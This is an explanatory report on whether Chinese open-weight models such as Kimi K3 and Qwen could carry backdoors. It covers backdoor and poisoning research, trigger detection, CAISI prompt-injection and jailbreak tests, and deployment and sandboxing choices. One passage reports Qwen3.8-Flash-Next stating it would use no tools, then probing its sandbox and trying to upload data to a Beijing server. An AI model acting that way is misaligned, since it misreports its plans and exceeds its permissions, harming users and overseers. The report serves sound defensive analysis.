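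*Sleeper Agents* reports contrary evidence, as does a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that Clarke and colleagues summarise. That study examined models that had learned harmful behaviour from narrow training. Further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples made the models behave well on ordinary prompts, but the harmful behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training material. A company that tested such a model with only ordinary questions would conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

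In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in a single round of training, whereas a customer would add clean data to a model that Moonshot had already finished. The experiment therefore does not show that a customer's clean data could activate a dormant backdoor in K3. It is more relevant to the fine-tuning data that customers collect, which companies often buy from contractors. A few hundred poisoned examples were enough to plant a behaviour in Qwen once they were mixed with plenty of clean data, so fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor as well as weaken one.

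Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a task and may also damage a hidden behaviour. Its drawback as a security measure is that a company that does not know the trigger cannot check whether it worked, and others who rely on the model face the same uncertainty. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee warn that every product built on an adapted model carries the original's behaviour. They assume that the behaviour survives adaptation, which the experiments support in some cases but not in others.

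### How well detection works

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. A trigger may also be a topic, a date or a kind of customer, which no list of phrases would cover.

Testers can sometimes detect a backdoor with a prompt that is only close to the trigger. In the cheating experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried a prompt that resembled the trigger but did not mention cheating. The model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model, so a tester who guessed roughly what the trigger was about might have noticed something. Souly and colleagues, however, found that their models mostly did not respond to phrases that merely looked like the trigger, so a close guess would usually have revealed nothing.

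Other methods examine a model's internal activity. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test of this activity could detect almost perfectly when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. They cautioned that deliberately planted behaviour might leave unusually clear traces. The test also works only while the model is processing an input that contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to confirming beforehand that it is safe.

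*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner for detecting backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and then checks which fragments change its internal activity in a characteristic way. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that produces flawed code would be harder to detect if the code looked different each time. The researchers tested the scanner on models far smaller than K3.

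Both methods need access to the weights, so outside researchers can apply them to K3 but not to a closed model such as Fable 5, whose customers depend on Anthropic's own checks. That supports Huang's argument that openness helps security, as long as somebody inspects the open models. A clean result would make a backdoor less likely but would not rule one out, since neither method has a known detection rate for triggers chosen by a skilled developer who expects people to look for them.

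### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the center's new name, lists among its tasks assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The center's published results on DeepSeek and Kimi concern other problems, which politicians and reporters easily confuse with backdoors.

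A censored model refuses certain subjects or repeats the official line on them, which anyone can discover by asking. If an AI agent has weak resistance to hijacking, an outsider can take control of it by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Any criminal can exploit that weakness, whereas a planted backdoor is useful to someone who knows the trigger. Sabotage would require the developer to have made the model harmful on purpose.

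The most recent evaluation of a Kimi model is the joint American and British *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from July. It covered only K3's cyber abilities and its safeguards, which did not stop the model from attempting attacks. It contains no results on censorship, hijacking or hidden behaviour, so the official assessment of the model that set off the argument about backdoors includes no published test for them.

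CAISI's spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro placed the model about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such findings about ability and price do not establish whether a model is safe to run.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3, for censorship. It asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for the most censored DeepSeek model, but only 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. The language of the question works somewhat like a backdoor trigger, but the behaviour isn't hidden, and Chinese rules on AI content are an obvious explanation for it.

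The oldest of these evaluations, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would derail them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

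A later result makes it less plausible that Chinese developers in general leave their models easy to hijack on purpose and call it carelessness. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded Zhipu's model, ran it on their own servers and gave it a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. They planted malicious instructions in this material, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software developed specially for GLM-5.2 sometimes succeeded, but they took more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with closed American ones. The most likely explanation is that resistance to hijacking depends on how much work a developer puts into it.

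### Suspicious behaviour in released models

Researchers can show from how models learn that a backdoor is possible. To demonstrate one in the laboratory, they plant it themselves, so they know the trigger and can compare the model with an untouched copy. People who investigate a released model have no known trigger and no untouched copy. They have to find an input that reliably produces the harmful behaviour and rule out ordinary error. To show that somebody planted the backdoor, they also need evidence of intent, such as the training data, testimony from inside the company, or a trigger too specific to have arisen by chance. Three cases have come close enough to meeting these requirements to attract attention.

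In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. When the prompt had no political content, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government also increased the share of flawed code, even though they were irrelevant to the programming task.

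This is a triggered behaviour in a released Chinese model, which a user who never mentioned Tibet would not have seen. CrowdStrike nevertheless thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line had given it negative associations with these subjects, which then affected unrelated work. The pattern also makes little sense as sabotage, because almost one program in five was flawed even without the trigger. An attacker would have gained only a modest increase in flaws, with no control over which kind.

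*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October that, in a test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Naming a US defence contractor, which would presumably interest an intelligence service more than Tibet, made the code 19% more likely to be hackable. This is a relative increase, so if 20 programs in 100 had been vulnerable before, about 24 would be afterwards.

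A saboteur would want a difference in this direction, so the result is stronger grounds for suspicion than CrowdStrike's, but it does not establish the cause. The model may have picked up a hostile slant toward American military work from its training text, as CrowdStrike supposed for DeepSeek and Tibet, or the wording of the prompts may have led it to write a different style of program. Repeating the test with contractors from other countries, and giving the same prompts to American models, would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a company that ships the code has a problem, and it can look for the flaws with the same reviews and scanning tools it uses on human-written code.

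The third case came closer to the popular idea of a backdoor. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere competes with Qwen because it sells its own models to companies that want to run AI on private systems. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, a defensive exercise from a Microsoft benchmark.

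According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The sandbox had no outside network access and blocked the attempt. Cohere wrote that the request would have reached the server from a developer's laptop with normal network access.

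Cohere estimated that this happened in less than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. A service that makes a million such calls a day could still see up to ten attempts. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times since August, and that Alibaba had not answered questions from the press. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, and outside researchers thought a training quirk more likely. Cohere's Nick Frosst nonetheless warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*), which is a broad claim to base on a rare event in one model.

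Three days later, the security company Check Point published an experiment on the incident, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. A model with a fixed secret address should have produced that address repeatedly, but this one produced 52 different destinations, some of them local or invalid (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). In another test, the order in which the prompt listed two file-transfer programs affected how often the model wrote a network command.

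These results are evidence against a fixed address, but the tests begin after the model has started to use a tool. Wes points out that they cannot show how often the model would attempt an upload when given a fresh task, which is the number a customer needs. The results also do not excuse the attempted upload, since nobody had asked for one. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor".

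The public record may be incomplete, because the House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their November report. In a heading in the published part, they warn that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The laboratory experiments support that warning for models from any country. On the public evidence, Huang was wrong to treat the whole fear as a misunderstanding, and officials who describe backdoors in Chinese models as a fact have not yet produced one.

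Companies can act before that dispute ends. Wes argues that the decision to replace a model needs different evidence from the decision to limit its permissions. He advises companies not to give Qwen3.8-Flash-Next broad autonomous authority until someone has investigated further. Whatever model they use, he also suggests that they immediately take one agent that is supposed to work offline, check which tools and network connections it can actually use, remove those it does not need, and confirm that it can still do its job.

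## Running Kimi K3 on one's own servers or someone else's

A company can restrict an agent most tightly when it controls the computers that run both the agent and the model. In his answer about backdoors, Huang described such a company, which downloads a model, adjusts it, and runs it in a harness inside a sandbox. American companies can also use K3 through a US cloud host or Moonshot itself, but doing so weakens or removes some of those protections.

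When Huang spoke on July 21, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot. The July 16 launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), offered the model through the company's apps and its API, which lets other programs send it requests, and promised the weights by July 27. Moonshot published them at midnight UTC on July 27, the evening of July 26 in the United States, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Huang's description applied to older Chinese models that companies had already downloaded, but not yet to K3.

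### The licence

Moonshot AI released the weights under its own Kimi K3 License, which lets anyone run, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge. The main conditions apply to large businesses. A company that sells direct access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue, from any source, in any 12 months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3".

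Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. A firm that builds K3 into a customer-service assistant is not exempt, because its customers see the output. However, it needs an agreement only if it also sells access to the model, because the licence does not count a finished product as a model service.

Moonshot's previous licence, for K2, had the display rule but did not require a separate agreement, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). He also credited Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". The K3 licence excludes any warranty, including one against infringement of other people's rights, so users would carry the legal risk if a court found fault with how Moonshot made the model.

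### The hardware sum

To run a model at a useful speed, a company has to hold its weights in the memory of its AI chips. The memory required is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights, before any working memory, the sum is:

| Precision | Bytes per weight | Memory | Chips with 192 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 8 |
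| 8 bits | 1 | 2.8 TB | 15 |
| 16 bits | 2 | 5.6 TB | 30 |

K3's design reduces the computation needed for each token, but not the memory needed to run the model. Most of K3's weights belong to groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion weights are used to produce that token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

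Moonshot AI released K3 in a 4-bit format, MXFP4, and prepared the model for it during the later stages of training, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. The 4-bit version is therefore the original, so a company can reach the first row of the table without using a degraded copy.

Hyperstack, a cloud provider, measured the actual download at 1,560.94 gigabytes, somewhat more than 1.4 terabytes. This is partly because every 32 weights in MXFP4 share an extra 8-bit number, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot also kept some parts of the model at 16 bits, according to Plushcap's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4-bit on a single 8xB300 Pod on Runpod* (2026). Eight 192-gigabyte chips hold 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 gigabytes too few for the model alone, and the machine needs more memory to store its users' conversations.

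Nvidia's servers usually hold eight chips, so a company cannot conveniently add a ninth. Hyperstack says that running the model with vLLM, a widely used program for this purpose, requires at least one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, though 16 of the older B200s also work. Each B300 has a nominal 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have roughly 700 gigabytes left for working memory once the model is loaded.

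Hosts use machines of this kind. An Amazon guide that HKU SPACE republished as *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* runs K3 on a single server with eight B300s. One setup in Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* uses two such servers, one to process users' prompts and the other to generate the answers, because the first job depends mainly on calculation speed and the second on memory speed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but its reason is efficiency, which matters most to a host with many customers.

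Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour on spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back. At that price, a machine costs about $46,000 over a 30-day month, roughly 30 times the $1,500 that Moonshot charges for 100 million output tokens. Counting output alone, the machine would match Moonshot's price at around 3 billion tokens a month, if it could produce that many. Most companies would need a reason other than price to run K3 this way, such as confidential data.

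Fine-tuning K3 can require much more hardware than running it. A common rule of thumb for retraining every weight with Adam, a standard training method, is 16 bytes of memory per weight. For K3, that is about 45 terabytes, or 234 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Companies usually train a small set of added weights instead, which takes far less memory. Fine-tuning, the first of Huang's safeguards, is therefore affordable mainly in this lighter form, and even full fine-tuning does not reliably remove a hidden behaviour.

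### The company's own servers

When a company runs K3 on its own servers, its prompts, documents and answers stay on machines it controls. A company has much the same control over a rented server that it administers itself, as in Amazon's guide, although the cloud provider physically holds the machine.

The weights in the company's copy stay the same unless the company changes them, so it can test one version thoroughly and keep using it. On the day of the release, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools for running the model and training it further, developed with engineers from Moonshot and Nvidia.

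A company running the model this way can use all of Huang's safeguards, but has to set them up itself. The weights come in a format that holds only numbers, but the loading instructions on Moonshot's page let the computer run program files supplied with the model. Amazon's guide turns on a similar setting. A careful company would read those files first, keep a fixed copy of them, and load the model on a machine with no internet connection. Amazon's sample request is also sent unencrypted, with "not-needed" in place of an access key. That may be enough for a trial on a closed network, but a company handling customer records would have to add encryption and a login.

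Moonshot warns that K3's output can become "highly unstable" if the harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and recommends a compatible harness such as its own Kimi Code. A company that would rather not rely on Moonshot's software for protection could use another harness. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

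### A US cloud host

A customer who uses K3 through a US host sends data to that host and doesn't have to send any to Moonshot. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that K3 became available on July 30 to customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who can use it without having their own chips.

A customer may buy access to a model from one company while another receives the data. According to Microsoft's catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*, the model runs on the infrastructure of another American company, Fireworks AI. Customer data leaves Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft's usual commitments about where it processes data do not apply. A bank that had approved Azure for confidential documents would have to assess Fireworks separately.

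Amazon's Bedrock service added K3 on September 21, and Moonshot began receiving a share of the revenue (吕, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon does not give model developers the text that Bedrock customers send or receive. Moonshot's share depends on how much customers use the model, so it presumably learns the volume of use, but calculating the payment does not require it to see customers' prompts.

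The host decides which version of K3 to run and when to replace it. Whether a customer can fine-tune the model depends on the service. Microsoft allows customers to import their own fine-tuned versions of popular open models through Fireworks. Bedrock's import service did not accept K3's design in August, according to *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026). A host's contract can be stricter than Moonshot's public licence. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, bars customers from using the models' output to develop competing AI, a restriction absent from the K3 licence.

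The customer can still run the harness and sandbox on its own computers, but the sandbox has to allow a connection to the model's host. The harness sends everything it puts in a prompt over that connection. The sandbox can stop the harness from reading the payroll folder, but if an employee asks the model to summarise a contract, the host receives the contract's text.

### Moonshot's hosted service

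Moonshot AI receives the prompts that users send to its own service. Its *Data Usage and Sharing* states that the company stores Kimi users' data in mainland China and may train models on it after removing identifying details. Users can opt a whole account out of training, which may take 30 days after an identity check. Moonshot promises not to train on data from its business plan.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) names a Beijing company as the operator and cites Chinese data laws. Moonshot's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) limits the general service to personal purposes such as learning and entertainment. A foreign business is more likely to buy access through the API. A Singapore company operates the API on "global infrastructure", according to Opper's *Moonshot AI*, so it is unclear whether an American customer's prompts are stored in mainland China. Wherever they are stored,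 Moonshot has its headquarters in mainland China, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

Moonshot controls the weights and can change them between requests, so a customer's earlier tests may not apply to the model it is using today. The customer can write instructions and choose settings but cannot inspect the running copy.

Of Huang's safeguards, only the harness and the sandbox still limit what an agent does on the customer's computers. They cannot keep a prompt from Moonshot, because the customer has to send it there to get an answer. Cutting off all outside access, as Cohere's sandbox did, would block the service.

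### What a sandbox stops

In the transcript by 林, Huang tells Allen that the sandbox can ensure privacy, security and access control. It controls access well, because the administrator lists the folders, programs and network addresses an agent may use, and the operating system blocks everything else. If K3 also runs inside the sandbox, the administrator can leave the list of addresses empty. As State of AI observed, this protection depends on the environment, not the weights, so it works equally well for an American model.

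The sandbox cannot prevent harm from mistakes in work that staff approve for use outside it, such as flawed code, a bad medical summary or a misread contract.

A sandbox also allows whatever the company has permitted. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can issue the wrong ones, and one that is allowed to read customer records and send email can email those records to a stranger. Moonshot says K3's training emphasised long, difficult tasks, and warns that the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when a request is ambiguous.

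Moonshot advises writing clearer limits into the model's instructions. That helps, but the model can still fail to follow them. Withholding a permission in the harness is more reliable because the model then can't take the action at all. A company could let K3 draft refunds and have an employee approve each one, or let it email only addresses already on the customer's account. Such limits make the agent slower and less useful, so companies are tempted to loosen them.

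### Who can host K3, and which route companies choose

State of AI objected that Huang relied too heavily on "just download it", because almost no company could host a model of K3's size. It expected most companies to buy access from a Chinese vendor instead. The hardware calculation supports the claim about hosting. Even Google Cloud, which wants customers to run K3 on its machines, calls serving a model of this size "an operational challenge".

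Analysts cited by China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) thought that most companies would struggle to deploy K3 themselves and saw the American clouds as the likely way to reach it. Using an American host addresses the worry about data going to China, as long as the customer checks who actually runs the model. But the customer still lacks the independence Huang described, because the host holds the weights and the largest hosts need Moonshot's agreement to offer K3.

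Moonshot has used that position to ask for money. In August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. A company that already runs its own copy for internal work is not part of these negotiations, and it could keep running that copy if Moonshot and a host had a dispute.

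No public count appears to exist of how many American users run K3 on their own servers, through US hosts or through Moonshot. State of AI gave no usage figures to support its prediction, which it published on the day the weights came out. Willison found that by then seven providers were selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so customers had little price incentive to send their data to Moonshot. Moonshot was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on July 19, according to Yicai, the Chinese financial news outlet that published 吕's report.

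The best evidence about how companies run Chinese models concerns models other than K3, such as the Qwen models that Airbnb runs on American servers. Airbnb may not be typical, because it is a large company with plenty of engineers. A smaller company that wants K3 in particular would probably find a US host most practical, but it should check that the hosting arrangement matches what Huang described before relying on his reassurance.

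## Claude Mythos and the argument that openness helps cyber defence

Huang thought the independence of running one's own model was especially important for people who defend computer networks. In the transcript by 林, he says that an AI agent that can write and debug code can also find security holes, so defenders need the same skill that makes people worry about hacking. He wanted security experts everywhere to have capable open models, use them to check their own systems, and share what they learned. This would create a large, varied defence with no central point to disable. He told Axios that if everyone relied on the same model, it would be "one single source of failure" as well as a single target.

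Huang applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos, the cyber model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. He wanted the company to offer it to "everyone". "Just because Mythos is not available, open models are available anyhow," he said. "So I think: Let Anthropic run."

Huang asked for access to Mythos as a service, not for its weights to be published. Anthropic can monitor how customers use a service, block an attacker's account and fix a weakness the same day. Huang's advice to harden strong models through testing and rapid fixes relies on that control, which Moonshot gave up when it published K3. His case for opening Mythos therefore does not necessarily support open weights.

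### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Earlier models could already find many vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, but Mythos was far better at building exploits, which are working ways to attack through those flaws. Anthropic reported that, when a user told it to, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

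*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most worried by Mythos's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack, and gives this as a main reason for the limited release. Anthropic offered the model to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could repair the most widely used software before attackers had anything similar. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Huang's company, Nvidia, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Nvidia was therefore a partner three months before Huang asked for everyone to have access.

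The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the programme, thought the restriction sounded necessary. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) summarised Anthropic's case that the software industry needed time to prepare and that other companies would probably have similar models before long.

### What the partners found and fixed

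By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical. One was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the visitor's browser.

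Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about 14%. The figure is low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and partly because Anthropic probably missed some fixes that nobody announced. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

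This weakens the idea that giving more people a strong model will improve defence in proportion. Additional Mythos users could send a volunteer more reports, but the volunteer would have no more time to deal with them. Companies that repair their own code are in a better position. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, which is less capable than Mythos but on general sale. Wider access helped them because they had staff who could make the repairs.

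### How access changed

Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings confidential, but in May it allowed them to publish, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

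Later in June, the release of Fable 5 gave the public part of what Huang would later ask for. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos but passes questions about cyber security to a weaker one, according to The State of AI. Customers could use Mythos's general abilities, but not its help in building exploits.

In June the US government blocked access to Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5 on national-security grounds, then lifted the block after weeks of negotiation with Anthropic. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, cites unnamed sources as saying that the White House planned to decide which companies could use future models. A White House official replied that such decisions rest entirely with the developers.

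The June block supports Huang's point about a "single source of failure" better than Anthropic's own restriction does. One order took two leading models away from their customers, including any who were using them for defence, which nobody could have done with models the customers had downloaded.

### Whether a ban would leave one model

A ban on Chinese models would still leave American defenders with several others. They could use closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and download open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. Huang's warning about a single model therefore does not literally describe the United States after a ban.

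Closed models from different suppliers can still fail on the same task. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in in July, the same attack code triggered the safeguards on several suppliers' models, so it turned to Zhipu's GLM 5.2. A defender in that position needs an open-weight model, and a ban on Chinese models would limit which ones were available.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a way to estimate the loss. Raschka looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched a given model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

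Defenders who had to give up K3.1 Pro for Ergo would therefore fall back by 84 days. In November the gap would have been larger, because Ergo was not yet out and no other American open-weight model scored as high. An older model may do just as well at sorting through the records of an attack. The gap could matter more to a team trying to find a flaw before an attacker with K3.1 Pro does. Raschka's index covers general ability, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model would do either job.

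The varied defence Huang described depends on having many different models in use, which openness alone does not ensure. If most companies adopted K3.1 Pro, attackers could study their own copies for as long as they liked, and a trick that worked on one company's agent might work on thousands. A ban would also reduce that variety by leaving fewer models in use.

### Reading source code and testing weights

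Huang's case for inspection draws on experience with open-source software. He says in the transcript that transparency lets the whole technical community examine and test the code and make it as strong as possible. In an ordinary program, someone reading the code can find the line that fails to check a password, fix it, and send the fix to every user. A model's weights contain no such line, and the tests researchers use instead cannot rule out a hidden behaviour.

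Knowing what the developer trained the model on would help, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Outsiders can also learn a good deal about a model without its weights. The British and American government institutes published their cyber tests of K3 on July 23, four days before anyone could download it. Weights do let researchers test a fixed copy repeatedly and look inside it, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that some of the institute's own safety research depends on this. But when researchers find a weakness, the developer has to train a corrected version and cannot make anyone replace the old one.

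Anyone could read OpenBSD's code, yet a bug in it survived for 27 years until Mythos, a closed model, found it. This supports Huang's wish to give defenders strong models more than his belief that people can make models safe by inspecting them.

### Attackers have the same weights

The main objection to Huang's argument is that attackers can download whatever defenders can. AISI warns that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban customers or withdraw it, and that users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. People can then share copies and run them unmonitored on private machines.

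Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, made the objection more pressing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past Claude's. The researchers publish through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the non-profit SaferAI had found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

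Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before publishing K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during development, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

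To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. Given the source code and a short hint, the model had to build an exploit that could run any code on the target. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81%. K3 had scored 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

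Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored about 57 percentage points higher than K3. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or one-sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than K3. A skilled user might also restore some of what Moonshot took out by fine-tuning the model on security material.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*), a more modest aim than making the model harmless. Like Huang, it also argued that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. The Chinese government appears more cautious. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware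 and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. If it adopts those rules and applies them to published weights, China could limit what American defenders can download, whether or not the United States does.

### How long the head start lasts

Restriction gives defenders a head start that lasts until someone releases a comparable model without safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It based this on short technical problems and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short problems, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on the ranges.

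On October 16 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. The estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, comes from comparing GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with earlier closed models. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the average lag in general ability at four months. Defenders with access to the best closed models may therefore have had somewhat longer to prepare than the general lag suggests.

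A test of K3.1 Pro itself points to a similar lag. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, and the K3.1 Pro weights from November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while the models anyone can download had become more capable.

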